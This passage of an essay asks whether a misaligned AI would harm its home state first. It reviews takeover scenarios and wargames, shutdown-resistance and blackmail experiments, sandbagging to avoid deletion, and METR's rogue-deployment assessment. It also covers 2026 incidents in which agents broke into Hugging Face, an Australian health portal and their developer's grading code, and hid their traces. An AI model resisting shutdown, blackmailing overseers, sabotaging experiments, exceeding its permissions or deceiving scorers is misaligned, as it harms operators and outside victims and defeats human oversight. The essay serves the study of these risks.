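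The exercise ended before that AI took over. The players concluded from how the game ended that it would probably rebuild its power and outmaneuver them, perhaps by hacking or manipulating people. They had also switched off every other AI that might have helped to find it. Up to that point, much of the damage came from the humans' own response and affected every country with servers to unplug. The AI gained more from the slow shutdown than it could have by attacking whoever could shut it down.

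A different session of the AI Futures Project's game tested a cautious and competent China that wanted to prevent both human extinction and American dominance. China had too little computing power and influence to make the United States agree to a pause, and the AIs won easily, exploiting conflicts between people. Physical destruction again came from people fighting over AI, who at one point used conventional missiles to destroy data centers with much of the world's AI computing power.

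### The order of harm

The table lists the cases in which an AI acts on its own. "Home state" means the United States where OpenBrain is the developer.

| Case | Main obstacles | Whom the AI acts against, in order | Who suffers first | What happens to the home state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race ending | OpenBrain, then the US government | OpenBrain and the US government, by deception; then everyone | People everywhere, at once | It loses control early, prospers, then dies with the rest |
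| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | OpenBrain and the joint committee | OpenBrain, by sabotage and lies | Nobody | It loses time in the race |
| AI Futures Project, Agent-4 in the competing-AIs story | OpenBrain, the US government, then Elaris's stronger AI | OpenBrain, by deception; then the United States, through other governments | Probably people in the new hosting states | It suffers cyberattacks and a costly treaty, then leads the world |
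| Smith and colleagues, Robot Insurgency | Unknown | Vehicles, robots and infrastructure worldwide | People in Los Angeles and elsewhere | Unknown, because nobody says who built the agents |
| Krueger's exercise | Everyone able to unplug servers | Not specified | Everyone who relied on the servers | It loses its servers, as other countries do |

In all three versions of Agent-4's story, its developer, OpenBrain, is both the first obstacle and the first target. That supports step 3 of the home-state argument, provided that "acts against" includes lying and sabotage. The stories support step 4 much less. Agent-4's deception of OpenBrain causes no immediate physical damage in the United States in any version, and in the race ending it makes the country richer for a while. The fighting starts only after the AI has captured its home state or escaped from it.

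### Who chose the targets

The stories show what their writers find plausible, and a small change in the plot can move the harm to another continent. Agent-4 has the same developer and much the same plans in the slowdown ending and in the later story. It accepts shutdown in the slowdown ending and nobody gets hurt, but in the later story it resists and drones hit the United Arab Emirates. That difference is the writers' choice and doesn't come from a discovery about AI systems.

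The two stories also don't provide independent support for each other. Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who both worked on *AI 2027*, helped choose the events of the sequel. Its main author tried other endings, ran into problems with them, and arrived at one very like the slowdown ending. He couldn't tell whether this revealed something about the world or only "a lack of imagination on my part".

Most of the authors and players also work in the United States, where it is natural to put American companies and officials at the center. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) is a partial check on this tendency because it was written for a European think tank, the Centre for Future Generations. In the fastest of its five scenarios, researchers at a leading American company grow uneasy because its models behave too perfectly, as if they had learned what their examiners want to see. The company's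 most advanced system, Pantheon, becomes skilled at tailoring its arguments to each researcher. When the US president asks the company to release Pantheon, the chief executive resists until Pantheon changes his mind.

So here too, a possibly misaligned AI uses persuasion on its developer. The worst attack, however, is misuse, because the model does what its users ask. Terrorists use a Chinese model that anyone can download, in a version without safeguards, to help design a virus, which they release at an international airport. Several travelers fall ill and a few die before a lockdown stops the outbreak. The deaths need not occur in the country that built the model. The victims Özcan and colleagues describe are mostly the people with the weakest defenses. They expect AI-driven cyberattacks to cause frequent outages in sectors without good technical defenses, and they describe many regions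 as unable to afford AI protection.

Even this check is not fully independent, because the Centre for Future Generations gathered informal feedback from other scenario projects, including *AI 2027*.

Players in an exercise can surprise its designers, which is an advantage, but exercises record only human behavior. RAND's players gave useful evidence about how American officials might respond to an attack by AI agents, but RAND had decided in advance what the agents would do. In the AI Futures Project's game, a person plays the AI. Steven Adler describes taking that role in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*. He played at a table with about a dozen people, including two who played the US president and the president's chief of staff. Each half-hour round represented a few months, during which the AI grew more capable.

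Adler rolled dice to determine the AI's values. The result was an AI that wasn't evil but would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity. Adler then chose whom it would deceive, flee or attack, and he admits that a real superintelligence would probably have had better plans.

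## Tests of AI models under threat of shutdown

Unlike Adler's game, in which a person decided what the AI would do to survive, laboratory tests record what an AI model itself does. Researchers put the model in a staged situation and let it learn that someone is about to shut it down, replace it or restrict it. Some models have lied to or blackmailed the people in charge of them, as step 3 of the home-state argument predicts. But in nearly all of these tests, only the operator, meaning whoever runs the model, can stop it, so the results can't show whether a model would act against its operator before acting against a government or an outsider.

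### A shutdown in the middle of a math test

Palisade Research ran the best-known shutdown test in 2025. A model had to solve a series of math problems, using a command to request each new one. Partway through, the model received a message that its next request would start a script to shut it down. According to *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026), in the first trials OpenAI's o3 interfered with the script in 79 of 100 runs without an instruction to allow the shutdown, and in 7 of 100 runs with one.

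Palisade's full study covered 13 models. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, reports that o3, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. With an instruction to comply, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% only when the instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction".

The user who ordered the shutdown had also asked for the math answers, so the model couldn't fully obey both requests. Google DeepMind researchers rebuilt the test in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* to see how much this conflict mattered. They ran each version 1,000 times on Gemini 2.5 Pro and counted anything except an immediate request for the next problem as a failure to comply.

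| Version of the test | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance mention of shutdown | 7% |
| Advance warning that a shutdown message may come and the model must comply | 84% |
| Clear statement that shutdown matters more than the math, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, but the model will also be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the math is finished | 100% |

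With the clearer instructions, o3 and o4-mini also complied every time. Threatening to wipe the model made no difference, although a model with a strong wish to survive should have resisted. Some resistance had remained under Palisade's own clearer wording, and Google DeepMind confirmed that Palisade's wording worked less well than its own. Google DeepMind's researchers concluded that models might still have a mild preference for survival, but that this test is too sensitive to wording to measure it.

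A commenter on the reanalysis objected that instrumental convergence should look like this in a model that also cares about instructions. On this view, the model works out that shutdown would prevent it from finishing, but a clear order outweighs that reasoning. Another participant replied that the model might want only to finish its current task, with no general tendency to preserve itself. In both accounts, the obstacle is whoever interrupts the task, which in this case was the user who had assigned it. The model interfered with a script and harmed no one.

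### Blackmail at a fictional company

In Anthropic's 2025 study of "agentic misalignment", each model handled email at a fictional company and learned from the messages that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. Models from several developers threatened to reveal the affair unless the executive called off the shutdown. Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96% of runs, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) describes a deliberately extreme version in which agents often left an executive to die in a sealed room by not reporting the emergency.

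These models acted against staff of the company using them, so the study is the clearest laboratory support for step 3. But the researchers had largely chosen the target. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), the longer technical version of Anthropic's post, includes a transcript in which the company's chief executive and chief technology officer had both approved the shutdown. The model had compromising information about only one of the people involved, so he was the only one it could blackmail. If the emails had exposed a government inspector's affair instead, the model might have threatened the inspector.

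A model can treat the company that runs it as an obstacle without treating the country as one. In one version of the scenario, the model's assigned goal was to serve American interests. Models that chose blackmail often reasoned that being shut down would end their ability to serve those interests, and they threatened an employee of their operator for what they described as the good of the United States.

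*SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that Opus 4 blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was an evaluation. This suggests that the models were not just playing along with an obvious test. Kutasov and colleagues favor the explanation that the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs do in the fiction it had learned from. The role of an agent was unfamiliar to it, because nearly all the safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted of conversations in which the model had no tools to act with. Consistent with this explanation, the model misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

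If that is right, the blackmail is weak evidence that models work out who can stop them and act against those people. A model following a familiar plot would turn on its makers because fictional AIs usually do.

#### Training the behavior away

Kutasov and colleagues tried several ways of removing the behavior, mostly from Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. They then tested whether the models would commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime in staged scenarios. Training on about 10,000 examples of good conduct in similar situations reduced the rate of misbehavior only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for it, the rate fell to about 3%.

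In the best method, the researchers trained the model on conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice. This reduced misbehavior to about zero with a small fraction of the data, even though none of the conversations showed an AI under threat. Separately, training on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude and on stories about admirable AIs reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%.

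Anthropic reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this test, but a low blackmail rate doesn't guarantee good behavior in other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a rate close to zero after training on similar scenarios, yet it still misbehaved in very different situations far more often than later models did. The experiments do show that resistance to shutdown isn't a fixed property of capable models. Omohundro's prediction allowed that careful design could prevent such resistance, and in these experiments some fairly ordinary training changed how a model treated the people about to switch it off.

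### Current models

Two large tests of current models from late 2026 produced very different results. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted shutdown requests into recordings of AI agents at work, mostly on programming tasks. The agents could check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from their operator. Across seven models and 63,000 requests, the agents failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of cases, depending on the kind of work. Zhang and colleagues tested 15 models in 142 scenarios where a simulated person let the agent handle a decision about itself, such as whether to accept shutdown or hand its work to a replacement. Agents showed self-preservation in 26.4% of these conversations, and in about 18% they also prevented the outcome the person needed.

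Both tests included Gemini 3.1 Pro. In Biyani and colleagues' test, it ignored or refused at most 1.1% of the signed shutdown requests in any kind of work. In Zhang and colleagues' test, it showed self-preservation in 64% of the conversations, the highest rate of any model, while the newer Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest, at 4%. The results probably differ partly because Biyani and colleagues gave the agent a direct order, while Zhang and colleagues left it a choice and defined self-preservation broadly. For example, they counted an agent as stalling if it returned the decision to the person who had delegated it, which many people would consider polite. Claude Haiku 5.5 did this in 43% of its self-preservation cases.

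The scenarios also show that agents acted to protect themselves and, sometimes more strongly, other people. When agents faced a restriction instead of permanent deletion, the share of conversations in which self-preservation blocked the outcome fell from 24% to 12%. Agents deliberately answered a knowledge test wrongly in 24% of runs when a high score would lead to their deletion, and in 5% when it would not. A coding agent resisted uninstalling itself in 10% of runs, but in 54% when its memory held the only copy of a free clinic's notes.

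Agents resisted most when asked to give up access or computing power (69%), while their resistance to shutdown was near the middle of the range. This fits a drive for resources better than a specific aversion to shutdown. A model that guards its resources would act against whoever tried to take them, which could as easily be a rival company as its operator.

An AI model threatened with termination may not act against anyone. In *SysAdmin* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 learned that it would be terminated if its success rate fell below 70%. It went back to tasks it had failed and tried to fix them, and said openly that it was doing so to stay above the threshold. It hid nothing and never gave itself extra permissions.

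#### Acting against the boss for other reasons

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) followed up the blackmail study with new scenarios. In one, Gemini 3.1 Pro worked as a research agent for a fictional team at Google DeepMind, its developer. Gemini had objected that an experiment would remove a model's ability to withdraw consent, and the project lead had overruled it. It interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs, secretly in 11 of them. Of the 11 other models tested, only one interfered secretly, in a single run. Several interfered openly, including Opus 4.6, which did so in 13 of 20 runs.

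In Gemini's case, as in step 3, the developer is both the obstacle and the target. But the model was objecting to a decision about an experiment and was not facing shutdown. Lynch and colleagues also searched deliberately for failures and adjusted this scenario partly using Gemini 3.1 Pro. In 12 of its 20 runs, that model suspected it was being tested. The results show that the behavior recurs in this setting, but they are weak evidence of how common it is elsewhere.

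In another scenario, a startup founder asked an agent on his laptop to help mislead investors about money he had paid himself. The agent, GPT-5.5, went along with much of this in some runs. In another run, it warned the company's lawyer and then the investors, although the founder had told it to stop acting. It acted against its user to protect people it didn't work for, so someone who knew only that it had turned on its user could not tell whether it was protecting itself.

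### Rogue deployments inside AI companies

For its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, the evaluation organization METR studied AI agents at work inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to information about how they used them. METR concluded that these agents could plausibly have started a minimal rogue deployment, in which agents run on their own without people's knowledge or permission, and that they plausibly had a motive to do so. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that the agents could not have hidden a large rogue deployment from an active investigation or kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down.

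METR did not report finding a rogue deployment, so this is a judgment about what agents could have done. To assess their ability, METR used six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and the companies' accounts of their own use of agents. Agents completed some software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. They were much worse at strategy and at anticipating an opponent's actions. A METR researcher also spent three weeks inside Anthropic, acting as a misaligned model. He found weaknesses in the monitoring, but current models would have had great difficulty exploiting them.

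The evidence for motive came mainly from cheating. Agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish, or to appear to have finished. Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at one difficult programming task, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026). An agent that cheats to complete a task might also take more computing power than it was given. Outside artificial scenarios, however, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power, and it put little weight on staged demonstrations of misalignment.

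A rogue deployment would begin on the developer's computers because the agents are already there. Many have the permissions of the employee who started them, so they can often start new programs much as a researcher can. The company also has enormous computing power. An agent would need its own weights to run a copy of itself elsewhere, and at Anthropic and OpenAI two people must approve access to those. On the developer's machines, it could use models that are already running.

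The AI would then target its developer first because the developer had the resources, even though it was also the party most likely to notice. The developer would be the first victim, losing computing power and control over what ran on its machines. But an AI seeking resources can easily turn to outsiders too. Opus 4.6 searched online and used a free AI model from someone else when an account it had permission to use ran out of credit mid-task. METR studied only agents inside AI companies, so its report can't show how often agents would choose an outsider's computers over the developer's when both were available.

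Harm to the developer would also be small at first. 80,000 Hours describes a deployment that could run about one copy of a leading model and that the developer would probably discover within days or weeks. METR expected sturdier deployments to become substantially more plausible in the months after its report, so these limits apply to models from early 2026.

### Motive, capability and evasion

A model may resist shutdown in a test because it has a motive to, because it is skilled enough to succeed or because monitoring is weak. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 29 tasks to score 13 models from 0 to 1 on each of misaligned motive, capability to cause harm and ability to evade monitoring, then multiplied the three scores. A model that scored 0.4 for motive, 0.7 for capability and 0.4 for evasion would get a total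 of 0.112. If training reduced its motive score to zero, its total would be zero however capable it was.

The models' totals ranged from 0.06 to 0.17. To test whether these totals predicted behavior, the researchers ran the models through 400 simulated cases of harmful conduct. Models with higher totals failed more often, with a correlation of 0.84 (1 would be perfect). Capability alone did not explain the differences, since GPT-5.2 failed less often than the similarly capable Gemini 3 Pro. Most models also scored higher on recognizing that someone was monitoring them (0.71 on average) than on inclination to sabotage controls (0.21).

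The correlation is weaker evidence about real loss of control than it looks. Many of the simulated cases gave the model a role that pushed it toward the misconduct, and all 13 models are now well behind the best available. The targets also varied with the scenario. In one case, an agent that was short of memory shut down a program competing for resources on the same computer, rather than acting against its overseer.

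Huang and colleagues give each model one score against a generic monitor, but the same calculation could be made for each party the model might act against. For example, a model might have a stronger motive to act against its operator (0.6) than against a foreign university with useful computers (0.3), and be slightly more capable of harming the operator (0.7 versus 0.6). If the operator watches closely, the model's evasion score might be 0.2 for the operator and 0.7 for the university. Multiplying the three scores gives 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.084 for the operator and 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.126 for the university. The university is then at greater risk, even though the model's motive score is twice as high for the operator.

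### Only one party to resist

None of these tests can fill in that calculation, because none gives the model a choice between obstacles.

| Test | Who could stop or overrule the model | Whom or what it acted against |
|---|---|---|
| Palisade's math test | The user | A shutdown script |
| Anthropic's 2025 blackmail test | The company employing it | The executive with a secret |
| Biyani and colleagues | The operator | Usually nobody; it kept working |
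| Zhang and colleagues | The person it worked for | Mostly that person's decision |
| Lynch and colleagues, research scenario | The project lead and colleagues | Their experiment |

If only one person in a test can shut the model down, a model that resists will act against that person. This result is equally consistent with a model that would always act against its makers, one that would act against anyone about to stop it, and one that would act against whoever was easiest to reach. These models would behave identically in the test, but could harm different countries once several governments and companies were able to stop them.

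Biyani and colleagues came closest to including an outsider by planting unauthorized shutdown messages in files that agents read while working. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32, while Claude Fable 5 obeyed one. On one set of tasks, Fable 5 also failed to comply with 23% of genuine requests when it had no way to check who was asking, compared with none when it could. Models therefore differ widely in whose orders they accept. But the agents could only stop or carry on, and could not act against whoever had planted the message.

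Tests with several parties exist for other purposes. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) has an agent negotiate for one person against another, for example over the price of a car, and measures whether it leaks secrets or concedes too much. The other side can walk away from the deal but cannot switch the agent off. The matched scenarios of Zhang and colleagues vary who is made worse off by a decision, but not who has the power to stop the agent.

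### A test with several off switches

A better test would give several parties different chances of stopping the model and then swap those chances around. Suppose the model runs a long research project for a company. The company, a government regulator and the foreign owner of the data center are each deciding whether to end the project. A university abroad has spare computers that would help the model, but no power over it. The researchers would run three versions, with these chances that each party stops the model:

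| Version | Company | Regulator | Foreign data center | University |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 20% | 5% | 0% |
| B | 5% | 50% | 20% | 0% |
| C | 20% | 5% | 50% | 0% |

The model could mislead or harm any of the four by the same means and with the same chance of success. It could also obey, object openly or copy itself elsewhere. The researchers would record whom it acted against first, whether it did so openly, and who suffered the loss.

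If the model targeted the company in version A, the regulator in B and the data center in C, it would be acting against whichever posed the greatest threat to it. That result would support step 3 in countries where the developer and its government are the main obstacles, and count against it elsewhere. If the model targeted the company in every version, it would have some other reason to single out its operator, perhaps one learned from fiction. If it targeted the university every time, it would be giving more weight to resources than to the danger of shutdown.

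Earlier tests suggest several precautions. The instructions should make clear that shutdown takes priority over the task, and the model should be able to verify who is giving an order. Some runs should contain no threat, to show how often the model acts against each party anyway. The researchers also have to define shutdown. *How to Count AIs* (2026) points out that stopping one copy of a model may not count as shutdown if the larger entity it belongs to continues. Building scenarios from real work would also help, because Biyani and colleagues found that outside judges were less likely to recognize such scenarios as tests.

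The number of runs needed depends on how often models resist. At the 26.4% rate that Zhang and colleagues found, 400 runs would produce about 105 cases of resistance. A model choosing among the four parties at random would pick each about 26 times. It would pick the most powerful party 40 or more times in only about one in 500 such experiments. At the 1.4% rate that Biyani and colleagues found in recordings of real developers' work, producing 105 cases would take about 7,500 runs.

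An agent usually has more ways to affect its operator than to affect a regulator, so giving the model equal access to every party is unrealistic. A second round could make the company much easier for the model to reach and keep everything else the same. If the model then acted against the company even in version B, where the company has only a 5% chance of stopping it, ease of access would have outweighed the threat of shutdown.

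## The 2026 incidents: who was hit and why

In 2026, AI agents made by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta entered real computer systems without permission. In these unplanned incidents, unlike in the laboratory tests, the agents could reach many parties, only a few of which could stop them. Most of the agents were in training or being tested, and most of their victims were outsiders with no power over them.

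The table lists the main cases, including one failed attempt.

| Developer and home state | Victim and its country | What the victim was to the agents | Known damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, US (May) | A German wiki | A place to exchange messages | Unwanted edits |
| OpenAI, US (June) | Services Australia, a government agency | A source of information | Agents read non-public files and wrote files to a server |
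| OpenAI, US (June and July) | OpenAI itself, US | The obstacle, and a source of information about scoring | An outage, altered test settings, loss of private grading code |
| OpenAI, US (July) | Hugging Face, US | A source of information about scoring | Agents read private records and code |
| OpenAI, US (July) | A customer of the cloud company Modal, country unclear | A convenient machine to work from | Agents ran their own programs on it |
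| OpenAI, US (probably) | US Department of Education | Probably a source of information | None, because the attempt failed |
| Anthropic, US (four cases) | Outside organizations, countries unclear | Part of a test, by mistake | Break-ins, and a malicious package in a public software repository |
| Anthropic and OpenAI, US, in British government tests | People and organizations online, countries unclear | A means of solving a test problem | 19 unauthorized actions, including an attempt to plant malicious code |
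| Meta, US | Another company, country unclear | Unclear | A break-in during testing |
| Google, US | Three companies, countries unclear | Unclear | Break-ins during testing |

### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* describes it as a New York company, so the agents attacked a company in the country where they were built. The fullest account of why they attacked it is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, prepared it after six days at OpenAI.

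In early July, OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a practice program through a specified flaw and bring back a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be broken into that way, so an agent with one of those tasks could pass only by cheating. About 95% of the agents that later joined the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

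OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart. On July 8, an agent stuck on an impossible task posted a request for help where other agents could see it, and they answered. Over the next five days, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on this unsanctioned message board. The hardest 22% of the tasks made up 93% of the tasks they discussed, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

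Within hours, the agents had worked out the correct flag for any task. But they believed that an automated scorer would read the record of each agent's work and fail any agent that had obtained its flag improperly. They therefore started several large projects to trick the scorer, and wanted to know how it worked. Some expected to find clues in records of other test runs stored at Hugging Face. When one agent found a way in on July 11, hundreds abandoned other projects to help. About 700 joined the attack, including over 90% of the 533 agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours.

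The obstacle was OpenAI's scoring, but the agents attacked Hugging Face, which had nothing to do with it. As METR understands it, OpenAI never ran the check that the agents expected, and the agents could have got full marks by submitting their flags. Someone who knew who had power over the agents would not have predicted the attack, because it depended on the agents' mistaken belief that the check would be run.

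#### Loyalty, sacrifice and the end of the attack

The agents recognized that the attack was unethical and outside their assigned task. METR found that they joined because they expected the results to help with cheating in general and because they were inclined to help their "peers". An OpenAI researcher pointed out that some of their training had taught them to collaborate, which might explain their inclination to help.

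Some agents did the opposite of what step 1 of the home-state argument predicts. They volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their tasks, and several crashed or ended their own runs while sending useful information to the others. Agents acting as recruiters looked for volunteers that had little budget left or no chance of a valid score. In Carlsmith's terms, these volunteers had little to lose. They still put a shared project ahead of their continued operation, much like Bostrom's AI that accepts shutdown because a successor will carry on its work.

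Early on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment. METR doesn't know why, but thinks something outside the agents probably shut them down. On July 13, Hugging Face shut out the rest. For the first time, the victim was also the one stopping the agents, but the agents METR quotes did not retaliate. One guessed that the service was overloaded and decided to wait. Another posted on the message board that its access no longer worked. This counts against the idea that agents naturally retaliate against whoever stops them, although these agents may not have understood that someone had stopped them.

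At least 20% of the agents METR studied also showed clear interest in falsifying the record of their own work, and about 7% of the records contained small, fairly obvious attempts to do so. In the cases METR saw, the agents aimed to fool the automated scorer, not the people at OpenAI. But a false record would mislead a human investigator too.

#### The limits of the investigation

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions about events between June 26 and July 13. The agreement left out earlier incidents in training, the later break-in at OpenAI, and any attacks the agents may have planned on the same message board against other targets. It also left out whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR's findings therefore explain one attack, not how these models generally treat people who can stop them.

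The investigators could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems or question the main model, which OpenAI had locked away. OpenAI supplied about 1,300 records of agents' work, which METR believes cover slightly over 90% of the activity on the board. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report. METR states that, apart from the removals noted in the report, OpenAI took out nothing important to the report's conclusions. METR accepted no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

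The records were too long for three people to read, so METR gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. These agents made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about, and METR could not rule out that its reading agents had lied. The finding that the attackers meant to deceive a scorer and not people is less certain than the number of agents or messages, because it relies more on the reading agents' interpretations, which tended to be charitable.

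### OpenAI as a victim

The agents harmed OpenAI's own systems before they harmed Hugging Face's. On June 26, they gained full control of an internal system that stored software for them, and on July 4 their heavy use of it caused an outage. Staff investigated, replaced the system and let the tests restart on July 7. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the agents escaped again two days after the cleanup and that nobody noticed this time.

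After the Hugging Face attack, the agents broke into more of OpenAI's computers. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked* (2026) adds that some of OpenAI's agents tried to conceal what they had done. OpenAI says, in a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026), that on July 19 five agents ran commands on its research computers, changed evaluation settings and took private grading code. Here the developer was obstacle, target and victim at once, as step 3 predicts. But an agent would want grading code to pass a test, and the code is of little use for preventing a shutdown.

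OpenAI was also slow to find out. Hugging Face announced on July 16 that someone had broken in, and the next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether OpenAI's data was affected. An internal alarm went off at OpenAI on July 19, and on July 20 the company found evidence that its own agents were responsible. A developer is normally best placed to notice misconduct, but here an outsider noticed the attack first and stopped what was left of it. OpenAI could have stopped everything but didn't know that it needed to.

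Other outsiders were hit because they were convenient. During the Hugging Face attack, the agents worked partly from a machine that one of Modal's customers had rented and left exposed. Modal said its own platform "was not compromised in any way", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

In May, OpenAI's agents took over pages of an old German wiki to exchange messages about their tasks. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) reports that they made some edits in the name of the wiki's administrator. Nolan's *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (2026) points out that OpenAI confirmed this only after journalists had reported it. Investigators later found more than ten other websites that OpenAI's agents had used similarly. Reuters' *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known* (2026) describes this wider activity as closer to spam than to hacking.

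### Tests that reached real organizations

Anthropic's agents hit outsiders for a different reason. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three cases in which its models had hacked real organizations (Chan, 2026, *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*). Anthropic had disclosed a fourth case by September 9.

The models had been practicing attacks in what their instructions described as a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic nevertheless judged their behavior misaligned, because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. The victims were within reach of models that had orders to attack something,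 but they had no power over the models and held nothing the models had specifically set out to find.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran one hacking challenge 122 times with several models. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a publicly used open-source program and to deceive the volunteers who maintain it. Although the institute could stop the agents, and did so within about an hour of discovering the problem, the actions it lists were against strangers.

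Ten runs in 122 is about one in 12, while three in 141,000 is one in 47,000. Much of this gap probably comes from differences in opportunity. OpenAI explains that the institute deliberately gave the agents internet access so that they could work as a real attacker would. The challenge and the mix of models also differed, so the figures don't measure how much more dangerous one test was than the other.

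An OpenAI model caused a similar incident at Irregular, a company that tests AI systems. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) attributes such incidents partly to confusion between developers and testers about how to run tests with internet access. Meta and Google confirmed cases of their own, reported in CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and *The Indian Express*' *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

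### Whose government websites

The most serious known entry into a government website happened in Australia. On June 18, an OpenAI model was researching spending on medicines during an internal test, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026). It ran into blocks on a portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, the national health insurance program. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent "didn't accept no for an answer, if you like," according to ABC News' *'Extreme concern': OpenAI agent hacked Australian public health website, prime minister says* (2026). The agent got around the blocks, opened non-public files and wrote files to an internal server. OpenAI found that the agent had reached aggregate statistics and internal file names, but found no evidence that it had reached patient records.

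Services Australia, which runs the portal, was an obstacle only in the sense that its blocks stood between the agent and an answer. It could not switch the agent off and did not know the agent existed. Hall writes in *OpenAI's agent hacking Australia is a warning for governments everywhere* that OpenAI discovered the breach in August and told the Australian government on September 10, through a generic public email address.

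More of the sites were American, but the agents did less to them. In late September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had accessed two Securities and Exchange Commission websites and data from the Census Bureau. The title of Moon (2026), *OpenAI's agents targeted and infiltrated US government websites*, overstates what happened, since the agents read public information. OpenAI found no evidence that they had entered accounts or changed anything at the commission.

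The research lab Transluce found a cruder episode, in which agents apparently from OpenAI tried and failed to hack the website of the Education Department's civil rights office, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (2026). Transluce also found agents misusing sites of the Justice and Commerce departments and of state governments in California, Maryland, Illinois, Texas and New York, but it could not clearly attribute all of this activity to OpenAI. Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on the State Department's website, according to a *New York Times* report quoted by Willison (2026). The department did not process them.

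None of these accounts shows an agent acting against a state because it was a state. In the Australian case, the agent was looking for statistics that the government had. Most of the activity that OpenAI had reviewed by September was routine research, in which agents went to government websites because those sites are authoritative sources of public information.

### The task, the connection and the power to stop

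If the agents had harmed those with the power to stop them, the victims would have been OpenAI's monitoring staff, the companies that run its data centers and perhaps American officials. Of these, only OpenAI was clearly the victim of a successful break-in, in which its own agents took grading code. Pistillo and colleagues cite what may be stronger evidence, an OpenAI report from October on "suppressing misalignment monitoring alerts and disabling misalignment monitoring". If an agent did this so that nobody could stop it, that would be a better example of step 3 than anything in the table.

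The task explains much more about who was hit. It set the agents' goal, which was a passing score, a statistic or a successful attack, and the internet connection determined whom they could reach. Chance played the larger part in the Anthropic cases, because the models would have attacked a simulated company if the test had been set up properly. At Hugging Face and in Australia, the agents were looking for something specific and went to the party that seemed to have it.

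If OpenAI had been a Canadian company running the same tests, its agents would still have attacked Hugging Face in New York for clues about the scorer and gone to an Australian government site for Australian health statistics. Of OpenAI's victims in the table, only OpenAI itself would certainly have been in Canada instead. The United States suffered more than one of these break-ins, but the attack on Hugging Face hit the United States because a company useful to the agents happened to be there.

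The sample is biased in ways that affect this conclusion. The agents started on their developers' own systems or in test environments, so developers were within easy reach and had the records needed to discover a break-in. If agents broke into their developer ten times and into outsiders ten times, but investigators discovered nine of the developer break-ins and three of the others, the developer would look three times as likely to be a victim. If the developer then published only three of its nine known cases, because no outsider needed a warning, the public record would contain three of each. Nobody knows how much uneven detection or selective publication distorted the 2026 record.

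All four developers are also American, so the table can't separate harm to the home state from harm to the United States. Incidents at a Chinese or French developer would be especially useful for telling the two apart. Many of the agents were also taking hacking tests with some safeguards switched off, so their behavior is a poor guide to how often agents doing ordinary work would break into anything.

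### A warning shot or a misleading word

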